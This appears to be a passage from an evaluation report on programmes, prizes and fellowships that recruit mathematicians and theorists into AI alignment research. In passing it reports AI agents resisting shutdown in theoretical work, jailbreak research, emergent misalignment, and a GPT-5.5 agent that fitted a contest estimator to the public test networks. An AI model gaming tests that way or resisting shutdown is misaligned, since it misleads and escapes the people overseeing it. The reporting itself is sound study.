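Three other government programmes had narrower aims, usually proof that a system will stay within stated limits. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20m programme funded partly by Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. A learning-enabled system is a machine with trained components, such as a self-driving car. Proposals were due in May 2023 and January 2024, and the first awards, in autumn 2023, totalled $10.9m. NSF excluded proposals that would make a system safer only as a by-product of making it more accurate.

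The call suited specialists in control theory and formal verification, who already prove that machines stay within limits. One award went to a team at the University of Pennsylvania that included Rajeev Alur, a leading theorist of verification. These researchers were easier to recruit because they didn't have to change subject much, but for the same reason many would probably have done similar work anyway. Alignment lacks the clear specification found in problems such as keeping a drone from hitting a wall.

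In 2024 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced AI Quantified, a program under the mathematician Patrick Shafto to develop mathematical guarantees about what an AI system can do, on single problems and on whole classes of problems. The work appeals to theorists, who are used to proving things about classes. But a guarantee that a model can solve a class of problems does not show what the model will try to do, so much of this work would not count as alignment. DARPA pays through contracts and often doesn't publish a full list of contractors, so outsiders have trouble counting the theorists or working out their share of the budget.

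ARIA, a British agency for high-risk research, went further with Safeguarded AI, a programme whose funding the University of Oxford (2025) put at £59m. The programme aims to pair an AI system with a mathematical model of the part of the world it acts on, a specification of what must not happen there, and a proof that its actions keep the probability of a violation below a set limit. For a power grid, the limit might be a one-in-a-million chance that the system's next decision causes a blackout, and the guarantee would depend on how accurately the model represents the grid.

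The theory strand has to supply a language for writing such models and proofs. A model of a national grid would combine many smaller models, and engineers need to know that their proofs about the parts still hold for the whole. Category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures fit together, is a natural tool for this, but few of its specialists previously had an obvious route into AI safety. ARIA set aside about £3.5m for the strand's first call in 2024, some 6% of the programme's funding. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists experts in category theory and formal verification, and ARIA has also helped fund the Dovetail fellowship for mathematicians.

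In a separate strand, nine research teams are developing methods for quantitative guarantees in applications such as infrastructure, healthcare and manufacturing. Two of the teams are led from Oxford, including one led by Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker on AI systems that run business processes. Both had long worked on the mathematics of verifying software, so this is another case of a funder bringing the problem to the theorists.

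ARIA originally placed Safeguarded AI under the heading "Mathematics for Safe AI". By September 2026 the heading was "Trust Everything, Everywhere", which also covers a programme called Scaling Trust. Mathematics may have become less central, although a change of heading is weak evidence of how ARIA spends its funding. ARIA still listed funding for Safeguarded AI as open that month, so a theorist who had missed the Alignment Project may have been able to apply there.

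The call for guarantees and the Alignment Project attract different people. A funder that asks for a guarantee specifies the form of the answer, so researchers who already produce guarantees can apply with little preparation. The Alignment Project left the form open and described the problems in the language of many disciplines. This makes it easier for an economist or a string theorist to apply, but it also makes more work for reviewers, who have to decide whether an unfamiliar method is relevant to alignment.

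### What an evaluator can check in 2026

The Alignment Project reached people outside the usual alignment groups. Some of its winners are well-known theorists who made their reputations outside AI safety, which is true of few other schemes. An evaluator could already establish how many of the 60 teams were new to the field, how that share varies by discipline, and whether newcomers did worse than established researchers at either stage of selection. The last comparison would show whether the rules on skills and earlier work kept out the people the call invited.

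Nobody can yet calculate a persistence rate. A six-month project that began in March 2026 ended around September and is due for its check in September 2028. The check on the ELLIS Institute's two-year grant is due in early 2030. NSF's programme is the oldest of the four, but a three-year grant from autumn 2023 ended only this autumn, so its check is due in late 2028. Neither NSF nor ARIA appears to have published a follow-up on its grant holders.

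The Alignment Project's grant holders must submit a final report. With almost no extra work, the institute could use it to ask what share of their research concerned alignment before the grant and what they plan to work on next. The answers would be less reliable than publication records, since grant holders have reason to please a funder, but the institute would have them two years earlier.

The 41 shortlisted teams that received no grant are worth following. The fund spent only staff time on their four weeks with a sponsor. If ten of them have carried out their plans with other money by 2028, a funder with a tenth of the budget might do well to offer sponsors to many theorists and grants to only a few.

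## Prizes for stated problems

Unlike a grant, which pays a theorist to attempt a problem, a prize pays only for success. A complexity theorist who would never apply for an Alignment Project grant can try a prize problem on a free afternoon and keep a failed attempt private. But most entrants earn nothing for their time.

### What the sponsor has to decide

The biggest choice in designing a prize is whether to pose an exact problem or an open question. In early 2022, Paul Christiano's group, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), ran a contest on an open question, eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. Entrants didn't have to prove anything, but ARC's staff had to read every proposal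 and judge which ideas were promising.

Prize submissions are easier to judge when the problem is stated exactly, because a proof is either right or wrong, but it is hard to find such problems in the first place.

The size of a prize probably matters less than sponsors hope. If a professor expects a problem to take a month and sees a one-in-ten chance of solving it, a $5,000 prize is worth $500 on average for that month's work, and a $50,000 prize is worth $5,000. Someone who takes on the problem for either amount mostly wants to solve it, and the prize shows them that somebody else wants the answer.

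A short deadline gets people started but suits programming better than proving theorems, which can take a year. Partial credit lowers the risk for entrants and encourages them to report why an approach fails. For someone who wants to change field, an offer of work may be worth more than the prize money.

Prizes can also prompt people already in the field to write. In 2018, Vanessa Kosoy, who was already working on alignment, published an essay setting out a research agenda based on learning theory. She later said that a prize had prompted her to write it.

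### ARC's matrix problems of 2023

In 2023 ARC offered $5,000 for a solution to either of two problems about filling in a table of numbers. In a small example, three quantities A, B and C each have a variance of 1. A and B have a correlation of 0.9, as do B and C, but nobody has measured the correlation x between A and C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | x |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
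| C | x | 0.9 | 1 |

If x were 0, the combination A − 1.4B + C would have a variance of 1 + 1.96 + 1 − 2.52 − 2.52 = −1.08, which is impossible. Mathematicians call a table positive semidefinite if no combination has a negative variance. Here that requires the determinant, (1 − x)(x − 0.62), to be zero or more, so x must lie between 0.62 and 1.

ARC's first problem was to tell quickly whether a table with n rows and only m known entries can be filled in so that it equals the product of a matrix and its own transpose. In the second, the known entries come from such a product, so a completion exists and the solver has to find one. ARC wanted both problems solved in roughly n × m steps. With 10,000 rows and 20,000 known entries, that is 200 million steps, while computing the whole product in the ordinary way takes a trillion.

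The problems came from ARC's search for a fast way to estimate a network's behaviour from incomplete calculations. A sensible estimate should never imply a negative variance.

The terms were good for theorists. ARC would pay for either a fast algorithm or a proof, under any hardness assumption already in the literature, that none exists. Winners could publish independently, or become co-authors if the result became a significant part of an ARC paper. The original three months were short for a problem of this kind, though ARC later extended the contest to the end of September.

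Nobody fully solved either problem. According to *Matrix completion prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), three entries earned $500 each. Elad Hazan, a learning theorist at Princeton, pointed ARC to a paper in which he had solved a related problem. Som Bagchi and Jacob Stavrianos posted a useful analysis as a comment. Shalev Ben-David, a complexity theorist at Waterloo, reduced the problem to computing the gamma-2 norm, which communication complexity researchers already study.

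ARC paid $1,500 in prize money and learned that it had probably not overlooked a simple solution. It had wanted the running time to grow only with the logarithm of the precision, so that cutting the permitted error from 0.01 to 0.0001 would only double the factor for precision. If the running time grows in proportion to one over the error, the same cut multiplies that factor by 100. ARC now guessed that only this second, polynomial kind of growth was achievable, and it weakened its requirements for an estimator. The estimate no longer had to rule out negative variances for every combination at once, only for a particular combination that someone had shown to be safe.

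*Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems* (Angell, 2024) confirmed ARC's guess by solving both problems with polynomial dependence on the precision. It recasts them as semidefinite programs, which are optimisation problems whose unknown is a positive semidefinite matrix. Rico Angell and Andrew McCallum had just developed a fast solver for such programs, so ARC's problems were a natural application. The paper came out in January 2024, after the contest had closed.

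### What the matrix contestants did next

Angell stayed in AI safety but moved away from theoretical work. In 2025 Angell, Jannik Brinkmann and He He published an experimental paper on why jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training, often work on several models. The problem and co-authors were new, and the paper came out within 24 months. ARC's prize may have helped bring Angell into the field at no cost to ARC.

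Stavrianos appears to have gone on to work with ARC. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) lists a Jacob Stavrianos among the researchers, visitors and collaborators behind a collection of tiny trained networks that ARC had been trying to understand. If this is the same person, a comment on a prize problem led to joint research that people outside ARC have commented on. ARC can offer newcomers visiting posts in which to continue their work, which most prize sponsors can't.

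Hazan's case is harder to interpret. In December 2023 Hazan, Xinyi Chen, Angelica Chen and Dean Foster published *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, about games with too many moves for a player to list, such as a debate where every move is a piece of text. Their algorithm's computing time grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, provided it can call an oracle that finds good ones. The paper is clearly alignment theory by someone from outside the field. But Hazan must have started the work before receiving the $500, and the same interest in alignment may have led to both the paper and the prize entry.

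Ben-David appears to have continued with quantum computing and query complexity. There is no clear record of whether Bagchi stayed in alignment. So one or two of the four award winners stayed in some sense, as did Angell, who won nothing. Four people are too few to give a meaningful retention rate.

### Prizes for a research agenda and for shutdown

In September 2022 the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), an Israeli non-profit, offered at least $50,000 for the best substantial contribution to Kosoy's agenda by 1 October 2023. Good entrants might also get a research post at ALTER.

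Part of the agenda concerns agents whose world is too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe exactly. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each hypothesis and assumes that one of them is true. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Kosoy and Alexander Appel, lets a hypothesis leave part of the world unspecified. The agent then chooses the policy with the best guaranteed result across everything the hypothesis allows.

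The prize was ten times the size of ARC's and gave entrants a year, but it required far more preparation. A specialist in matrix algorithms could understand ARC's problems in ten minutes, whereas a learning theorist needed weeks to learn Kosoy's definitions before knowing whether they could contribute anything. That time would be wasted if somebody else won. The offer of a post was probably the best part of the design, because anyone who had learned enough to win was also ready for the job. ALTER doesn't appear to have published a follow-up of the entrants, so outsiders can't tell how many it recruited.

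The AI Alignment Awards, funded by Open Philanthropy, had a lower threshold. They opened in November 2022 and offered top prizes of up to $100,000 for work on two problems. One was goal misgeneralisation, where a system remains capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The other was the shutdown problem, how to design a useful agent that lets people switch it off and doesn't try to influence whether they do. The organisers received 118 entries and gave main prizes to a handful.

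One winner, Elliott Thornley, an Oxford philosopher who worked on decision theory, proposed training agents to have no preference between running for different lengths of time. If such an agent might be shut down after either five minutes or an hour, it has no reason to give anything up to change which happens. It can still prefer good work to bad work within either period.

Thornley continued to work on the problem, and proved in a 2024 paper in *Philosophical Studies* that agents satisfying some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause their own shutdown, even when they must give up a lot to do so. The same year, Thornley and four co-authors trained simple agents in small grid worlds, using a reward that shrinks when an agent repeatedly chooses lives of the same length. The agents learned to vary the length while still pursuing their goals effectively. Thornley defended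 the proposal further in a 2025 publication. Most of this work came after the award in July 2023, and referees and co-authors unconnected with the prize had read it.

That is the best record of any prizewinner in this group, but the awards may not explain it. Thornley also held a fellowship for philosophers at the Center for AI Safety in 2023, which provided colleagues and paid for several months to learn the subject. The contest provided a well-defined problem and a reason to write a long proposal. An evaluator who counts Thornley as a full success for both schemes will overstate their combined effect.

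### Predicting one neuron, then thousands

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) returned to precisely stated problems in May 2026 with the White-Box Estimation Challenge, which it runs with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning contests. In this challenge, white-box estimation means predicting a network's average output from its weights, whereas Open Philanthropy's call used the term for estimating the probability of a rare output. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* explains that ARC eventually wants to know whether a highly intelligent system would undermine human control in some unusual situation, even if the system can tell when it is being tested.

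The contest begins with a much simpler problem, finding the average output of one neuron. The neuron receives a number drawn from the standard bell curve and outputs that number if it is positive, or zero if it isn't, a function called ReLU. Its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Someone who didn't know the formula could draw 10,000 numbers and average the neuron's outputs. The outputs have a standard deviation of about 0.58, so the estimate would typically be off by 0.58/√10,000, or about 0.006. One more decimal place of accuracy would take 100 times as many samples.

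The formula is exact for every neuron in the first layer of a network with bell-curve inputs, because a weighted sum of such inputs also follows a bell curve. In later layers it is an approximation. Suppose a neuron in the second layer receives the difference between two independent first-layer outputs. This difference has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.826. If it followed a bell curve, the neuron's average output would be 0.399 × 0.826, or 0.329. The true average is 0.282. The formula's error, 0.047, is about nine times the typical error from 10,000 samples.

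In a wide network each neuron adds up hundreds of outputs, and their sum is much closer to a bell curve. But the small remaining errors feed from each layer into the next, and a deep network has many layers. Neurons in the same layer also respond to the same inputs, so an estimator has to track how they vary together. A layer of 256 neurons has 32,640 pairs and about 2.8 million triples, and a layer of 1,024 has about 178 million triples.

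ARC's own method, cumulant propagation, carries forward each layer's averages and covariances, along with higher-order statistics called cumulants that measure departures from a bell curve. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) showed that the method beats random sampling for wide networks with random weights. It breaks down as networks get deeper, and ARC hoped entrants would fix that.

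In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares the plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, and adapting the estimate at each step of training would be the inductive step, which Hilton expects to be much harder. One network in the collection of tiny trained networks has just 432 parameters, and ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match the accuracy of sampling on that network. A winning entry is therefore useful to alignment only if someone can extend it to trained networks.

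### Three rounds and $150,000

ARC first announced prizes of at least $100,000. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) then announced another $50,000 for an earlier round.

| Round | Key date in 2026 | Neurons per layer × hidden layers | Main prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | Opened 28 May | 256 × 8 | None |
| Phase 1 | Opened 18 June | 256 × 32 | $50,000 |
| Phase 2 | Closed 17 October | 1,024 × 16 | $100,000 |

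In both paid rounds, 80% of the prize money was for the three most accurate entries and the rest was for the best algorithmic contribution, which ARC would choose at its discretion. Each entry had a computing budget equivalent to roughly 65,000 runs of the network. AIcrowd compared each entry's answers with averages from about a billion runs.

jamesrahenry, in *predicting a network without running*, counts 311 entrants in Phase 1. The $50,000 works out at about $160 per entrant, so few people can have entered for the expected winnings. jamesrahenry is a security engineer who finished 133rd.

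Sampling methods led Phase 1 when the public ranking closed. The best entries chose their inputs deliberately instead of at random. Doubling an input to these networks doubles the output, so only an input's direction matters. Several teams therefore used a Kerdock design to spread 66,048 directions over a sphere. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) describes a theorem by one entrant, Kellen Heraty, that applies to an idealised, infinitely wide network of the same depth. In that setting, the design's error is within 0.0233% of the lowest that any fixed set of the same size can achieve without negative weights. Another entrant proved which property of the design makes it work.

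These theorems came from a contest about writing code. But ARC was less interested in sampling, because an intelligent system might behave well on every sample. The scoring had rewarded something other than what ARC wanted. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) announced wider, shallower networks, chosen explicitly to help methods like cumulant propagation.

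The organisers also had trouble with the meter that counted computation. One entrant found an operation that the meter undercounted, used it, and then reported both the bug and the resulting score. The organisers removed two entries at the top of the Phase 1 ranking whose errors were far lower than any published method could explain. In Phase 2 they banned all calculation outside the meter, so some code allowed in Phase 1 would now disqualify an entry. A sponsor who wants automatic scoring is likely to spend months dealing with problems like these.

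Formulas easily beat sampling in the wider networks of Phase 2. *Everything we tried* describes how 504aldo, a one-person team, started from ARC's published method, which would have used 3.7 times the permitted budget. By September, 504aldo had a version that used about a quarter of the budget, with an error roughly 180 times smaller than that of ARC's simplest covariance baseline. The team placed tenth out of 139.

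504aldo published the code and a list of 25 failed ideas five weeks before the deadline. Some entrants submitted exact copies, but others checked and extended the work, as a recruiter would hope, though they were still competing for ARC's money. One found that changing a single constant reduced the computation further. Another tested one of 504aldo's claims in a different estimator and got a contrary result, which led 504aldo to correct the description of what had been measured.

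AIcrowd planned to close Phase 2 on 19 September and announce the results on 1 October. It moved the closing date to 17 October, and an entrant's forum message gives 15 November as the date for naming the winners. By early December neither ARC nor AIcrowd appeared to have published a final list, so the public rankings remain provisional. AIcrowd had planned to rerun every finalist's code on fresh networks, which could change the order.

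### Who entered, and how much the AI models did

Anyone could enter, and most people entered under usernames, so the theorists among them can't be counted. The named entrants came from a wide range of backgrounds. One strong team borrowed a technique from cosmology. *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) came from AE Studio, which already does alignment research, so that entry recruited no outsider. The paper lists Claude Opus 5 as an author.

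ARC encouraged entrants to use AI models as much as they liked and to disclose it. Nearly all the late Phase 1 write-ups report that AI agents ran most of the experiments under a person's direction. One entrant, whose 82-page report was one of the most thorough, never opened a code editor. The entrant 504aldo had Claude write every line of the estimator, but chose the directions, read the measurements and decided what to submit.

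The models' work needed checking. One entrant noticed a sudden improvement and asked a second model to investigate. The second model found that GPT-5.5 had fitted the estimator to the public test networks. The entrant later tried to use AI models to learn more about the subject, but gave up because the effort seemed unlikely to be worthwhile. A person can therefore do respectably in such a contest without learning much about estimation.

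The prize for algorithmic contribution was meant to counter this. In the *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), staff at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) said they were more interested in new ideas about estimation than in finely tuned constants or opaque AI-written code, and would be sceptical of write-ups that stated a model's guesses as fact. According to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026), ARC would review roughly the top ten entries for this prize, possibly more, so a theorist with a good idea but a slow program could still miss out.

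The contest also produced at least one puzzle that would suit a theorist. In Phase 1, multiplying the answer from one standard formula by about 0.992 cut the formula's error by a factor of three. Two teams found nearly the same number by trial and error, but nobody had been able to derive it. ARC could offer a small prize for an explanation.

But AI models may soon solve most such puzzles. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened to one of ARC's conjectures. With random sampling, the squared error after n samples is proportional to 1/n. Adding these errors for every n gives a multiple of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. ARC conjectured that one can always find an estimator that uses the structure of the computation and keeps this total finite.

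ARC researchers and visitors put about a person-year into the conjecture. Just before they planned to release their paper, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which ARC then verified in Lean. Hilton and colleagues now consider the project a strategic mistake, mainly because they should have expected that AI systems would soon be able to solve a formal problem like this one. ARC has moved more of its effort to conceptual work, writing and infrastructure.

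This weakens the case for using prizes for exactly stated problems to recruit theorists. If ARC had offered $50,000 for that conjecture in early 2026, it might have paid for a good answer without recruiting anyone. The prize would still have been worth paying if ARC needed the answer. A sponsor who wants to recruit theorists could instead reward them for improving a definition, or for posing a problem that alignment researchers then choose to work on. Such entries are harder to judge, and AI models have made long, plausible essays very easy to produce, so the sponsor would probably have to interview the finalists.

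### Evidence from other fields

The best-known evidence that prizes help research topics grow comes from prizes for past work, not prizes for solving stated problems. In *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (2021), Ching Jin, Yifang Ma and Brian Uzzi compared topics whose researchers had won a scientific prize with similar topics that had no winner, covering more than 11,000 topics in 19 disciplines. Over the five to ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics produced 40% more papers, attracted 37% more new entrants and retained 55% more scientists. Extra research funding didn't explain the growth.

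The prizes studied were mostly awards for past work. Committees choose topics that have already produced something impressive, and they may be good at spotting topics that were about to grow anyway. Comparing prizewinning topics with others that had grown similarly beforehand reduces this problem but can't remove it. A prize offered for an unsolved problem also reassures a young theorist less than a respected award to someone who has succeeded. Growth was stronger when the prize belonged to a particular discipline and honoured recent work, so an alignment award from a theory society might do more for recruitment than another bounty from an alignment organisation.

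Awards can also encourage winners to leave their field. In *Prizes and Productivity* (2015), George Borjas and Kirk Doran compared Fields Medal winners with mathematicians who had come close to winning. The winners published less after the medal, partly because they began exploring unfamiliar subjects. That is encouraging for anyone trying to recruit a famous mathematician into alignment, but it also suggests that the winner of an alignment award might move on to other subjects.

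The most relevant evidence on prizes promised in advance comes from *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (2010), in which Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani studied 166 scientific problems that companies had posted on the InnoCentive website. Solvers were more likely to win when the problem was further from their own field. Prizes can therefore reach useful outsiders whom a sponsor would not have thought to invite. However, the study measured success on individual problems, and the companies had no reason to care whether a solver ever returned to the subject.

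### Which contestants stayed

The 24-month check has come due for the two 2023 contests with named winners.

| Prize | Money | Entries | Known to have continued | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix completion | $1,500 paid | Not published | Stavrianos, probably; Angell, without an award; Hazan uncertain | Late 2025 |
| AI Alignment Awards | Top prizes of up to $100,000 offered | 118 | Thornley | July 2025 |
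| ALTER | At least $50,000 offered | Not published | No follow-up data | 24 months after any award |
| White-Box Estimation Challenge | $150,000 offered | 311 in Phase 1 | Too early | About late 2028 |

None of these schemes has a known persistence rate. The people named here give a flattering picture because winners are easy to trace, while the other 100 or so entrants to the AI Alignment Awards are not. Tracking only winners can also understate what a scheme achieved, since it would leave out Angell, who solved a version of both matrix problems.

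The share of entrants who become lasting recruits is bound to look low for a large contest if it includes everyone who entered, because many will have spent only an evening on it. A fairer rate would include only entrants who published a write-up. jamesrahenry counts 20 participants who shared their findings in Phase 1, and ARC could now ask each of them what they worked on before May 2026. Even if the rate is low, the cost per lasting recruit could be reasonable. If three of the 311 Phase 1 entrants were newcomers who stayed, the main prizes would have cost $50,000 for each of them, not counting AIcrowd's fees and ARC's staff time.

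In late 2028 an evaluator should look for work by these people on trained networks, done without a prize on offer, because another paper on random networks could be left over from the contest. The evaluator should also ask the authors to explain the main idea in conversation, in case an AI model wrote the paper.

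## Fellowships and residencies for mathematicians and complexity theorists

Fellows spend weeks in regular conversation with someone who already works on alignment, whereas prize entrants mostly work alone. The organiser also sees how a fellow thinks before offering a longer post. Most schemes for theorists start with an advertisement and a test of ability, followed by a few weeks of teaching or mentored research. The best fellows then get an extension or a job.

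### From a mailing list to a desk

In June 2026, MATS, which places about 120 fellows at a time with mentors in AI safety, advertised on DMANET, a mailing list for researchers in discrete mathematics and algorithms. *Apply by Jun. 7* (Dhan, 2026) offered a stipend, housing, computing and well-known mentors. But it contained no open problem, didn't mention MATS's theory track, and gave readers four days to apply. MATS sent the same text to a list for people who work with language data.

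Dovetail made a better pitch to mathematicians. It is a small group working on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and a model of the world. In April 2026 the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) ran a notice in its bulletin for applicants with strong mathematical research ability, with or without AI safety experience. Dovetail included links in its call to one-page problem statements, so readers could tell in ten minutes whether the work appealed to them.

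A personal invitation can recruit theorists when advertisements don't. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes a two-week visit by someone who had been curious about ARC since Paul Christiano founded it in 2021, and who went after Mike Winer, a physicist, suggested it.

Dovetail then holds a 20-minute conversation and an hour-long interview with applicants before paying £200 for a research proposal that should take six to ten hours. Iliad, an organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, selects people on "estimated mathematical strength" (Iliad, *Announcing*, 2026).

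MATS has far more applicants and uses scores to sort them. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, technical execution made up 35% of the score on the experimental track in summer 2026, and mathematics made up a fifth of that. Mathematics therefore counted for 7% of the total, so a good theorist who applied to this track by mistake could easily fail. Applicants to the theory track instead submit written evidence of hard formal work.

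A fellow's performance is hard to predict from an application. MATS (2026) found that a standard coding test predicted admission in three cohorts but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. In three cohorts, everything on the application together explained 8% to 34% of the variation in those ratings. Mentors rate only the people MATS admits, which weakens any correlation, but the figures are still a reason to ask applicants for a sample of real work, such as Dovetail's proposal.

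Iliad runs separate programmes for teaching and research. Its Intensive is a full-time course, usually four weeks long, with a new module and about six and a half hours of study each day. Iliad's *Announcement* lists learning theory, interpretability, agent foundations and debate among the topics, and says that excellent students can go on to the Iliad Fellowship for mentored research. Around 20 people wrote the course materials, which Iliad (2026) has published with exercises and solutions, so a mathematics department could run much of the course itself.

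Visitors to ARC start on research immediately. They meet a mentor for at least an hour a week, and often two or three, and typically spend a quarter of their time collaborating or learning about other people's work. For its MATS fellowship places, ARC prefers people who can be productive without a formal problem statement, according to MATS's advertisement, *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*. This preference makes sense because an AI model settled ARC's own formal conjecture.

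ARC is also the most explicit about how visits lead to jobs. It offers visiting posts year-round and says that most of its team started as visitors. In 2023 it expected to invite about half of its visitors to join full-time, with most salaries between $150,000 and $400,000.

### Pay, length and places

| Scheme | Length | Pay | Intake | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iliad Intensive, 2026 | 3–4 weeks | $5,000 in total | 16 of 40 applicants in April | Mathematical strength |
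| Iliad Fellowship, autumn 2026 | 3 months | $6,000 a month | Not published | Mathematical research, or success in the Intensive |
| PIBBSS–Iliad residency, early 2026 | 6 weeks | $6,000–$15,000 in total | Not published | Doctoral-level research experience |
| PIBBSS fellowship, 2022–24 | About 3 months | $3,000 a month in 2022 | 20, then 18, then 12 | Research experience and a match with a mentor |
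| MATS theory track, 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month | Up to 36 offers in summer | Scored application, then mentors' own tests |
| ARC visit | Typically 10 weeks | Not published | Not published | Strong theoretical background |
| Dovetail fellowship, 2026 | 10 weeks | £30 an hour | 4–6 | Two interviews and a paid proposal |

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) pairs researchers from other fields with alignment mentors. Mathematicians are a minority of its fellows.

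The size of the stipend probably matters little to the youngest applicants. MATS paid $4,800 a month in summer 2023, and 30% of the alumni it later surveyed said they would have taken part without a stipend. MATS also gives each fellow $8,000 a month for computing, which is more than the stipend, but someone proving theorems may use little of it. A funder recruiting only theorists could spend that money on longer fellowships.

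Ten weeks is a short time to learn a subject and prove something new. Dovetail warned applicants in 2026 that fellows need about six weeks to learn enough agent foundations to see how the problems fit together. In an earlier report, Dovetail estimated that this took about three months, and it extended the fellowship by four months. Iliad (2026), by contrast, added three 11-week cohorts before the end of the year, arguing that "timelines are short" and the field needs people sooner. Eleven weeks could be enough for someone who has already taken the Intensive.

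Long stays also exclude people with jobs. A doctoral student may be able to leave for a summer, although one MATS alumnus said this had slightly harmed relations with a supervisor. A professor has more trouble getting away during term. PIBBSS's *Research Residency 2026* offered exceptional applicants remote places so they could keep their academic posts, and paid people according to seniority.

The organisers of PIBBSS came to prefer experienced researchers after fellows with little research experience struggled in 2022. The typical fellow in 2023 had about three more years of experience. But a programme also needs mentors who can help experienced researchers. Dovetail turned down some applicants because their mathematics was already too advanced for its leader, Alex Altair, to help them.

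Organisers disagree about whether a fellow should produce a paper. After the 2022 fellowship, PIBBSS complained that academic incentives led fellows to aim for papers when a forum post would have reached other alignment researchers sooner. But for an untenured mathematician, a paper may be the only way to justify the summer to a department. Dovetail asks for a write-up of any kind. Its first fellows produced four explanatory articles, two posts with small original results and two statements of opinion, but no papers. Altair thought the lack of papers was partly his own failing. He also thought that three months is usually too short to produce a paper in agent foundations, though it can be enough for one based on experiments on a small model.

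Iliad asked residents for a research proposal and promised to help them submit it to funders for another six to 24 months of work. That is probably the best thing to ask of a theorist after six weeks, because a proposal requires choosing a problem and defending the choice, and AI models can't yet be trusted to do either. But the proposal is worth much less if no funder is accepting applications.

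### When mentors or money run out

Vanessa Kosoy, whose research agenda was the subject of ALTER's prize, planned a mentorship programme for two to four mathematicians or theoretical computer scientists. Applicants would have needed to have proved original theorems, and she intended to test them on several mathematics problems. Participants would have spent three months on a stipend, mostly online, with a two-week workshop in Israel or Europe. Each would have taken an existing idea from her agenda and explained it more rigorously, perhaps proving some basic results.

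Kosoy cancelled the programme for lack of funding and told people who wanted to work with her to apply to PIBBSS, where she was a mentor for the 2026 fellowship. She no longer had to raise stipends or organise housing, but her applicants also had to meet PIBBSS's criteria, and any further fellowship at CORAL, her research organisation, depended on money it might not have. Her whole programme would have cost a funder less than a typical university grant.

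Good mentors are scarce even in well-funded programmes. In one MATS cohort, some mentors took fewer fellows than MATS had offered them, and MATS ended up with 77 fellows instead of the 80 it wanted. PIBBSS had 11 mentors for 18 fellows in 2023 and let a handful of fellows work without a mentor. Altair let his four fellows choose four different projects and could not keep up with all four. He later thought some of the fellows would have been just as happy to share a project.

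Theorists seem to be the most affected by this shortage. Of the 2,203 people who applied to MATS for summer 2026, 687 ticked theory as one of their tracks. Mentors ranked 75 of them, of whom 36 received offers and 39 went on the waiting list. Applicants who had ticked theory made up 62% of the 63 people on the waiting list, compared with 29% of those who received offers.

Applicants could select several tracks, so some of the 36 may have gone to experimental mentors. Theory mentors may also name more reserves. But a shortage of theory places would produce the same pattern. If that is the cause, MATS had up to 39 people whom mentors wanted but no one had room for, and adding one more complexity theorist to supervise three of them might do more for recruitment than attracting a thousand more applications.

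PIBBSS's funding has been insecure. It cut the closing retreat in 2024 to save money, and could not open applications for 2025 until a funder had confirmed its support. Funding was also uncertain for the residents who finished on 13 February 2026. They left with proposals intended for Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and AISI, but AISI never opened its second round and Coefficient Giving was moving to larger grants, so they had fewer places to apply.

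### The pull of experimental work

The T in MATS, which originally stood for "theory", now stands for "transparency". In summer 2026, about three times as many people with offers had selected the experimental track as had selected theory. MATS says that after the winter of 2023–24 it also planned to screen more applicants for software engineering skills.

Most of the jobs are in experimental work. Anthropic's fellowship, which is largely experimental, has taken more than 200 people since early 2025, and over 65% of them have published work from it. A mathematician who finishes ten weeks on agent foundations with an unfinished lemma has to compete with people like these for the next post, and few employers will pay for more theoretical work.

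Some programmes count the move towards experiments as progress. PIBBSS said the improvements in its 2024 fellowship included more work on current machine-learning systems and more results ready for publication. Only about four of that year's 12 projects were mainly mathematical. In one of the others, a fellow who had come from biomedical research found patterns in the features that a common interpretability tool extracts from language models.

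Martín Soto moved from decision theory to experiments on language models. At PIBBSS in 2023 he worked on updateless decision theory, which asks whether an agent should follow the plan it would have chosen before learning certain facts. The organisers, Nora and Dusan (2024), report that he found an algorithm with many but not all of the properties he wanted. In 2025 he co-authored a well-known paper on emergent misalignment, which found that a language model trained to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. There is no evidence that he changed direction for the sake of a job.

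Soto's move is no loss to AI safety, and the emergent misalignment paper has probably influenced more people than another theorem on updatelessness would have. But a funder who pays for theory wants to know how many fellows still do theory, so an evaluator should report both the share of fellows who still work on alignment and the share who still work on it as theorists.

### What the follow-ups found

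| Follow-up | Method | Coverage | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 | Survey of the first four programmes | 72 replies, 46% response | 78% working on alignment |
| MATS, 2025 | Opt-in survey | 123 replies, response rate not published | Most report a later publication |
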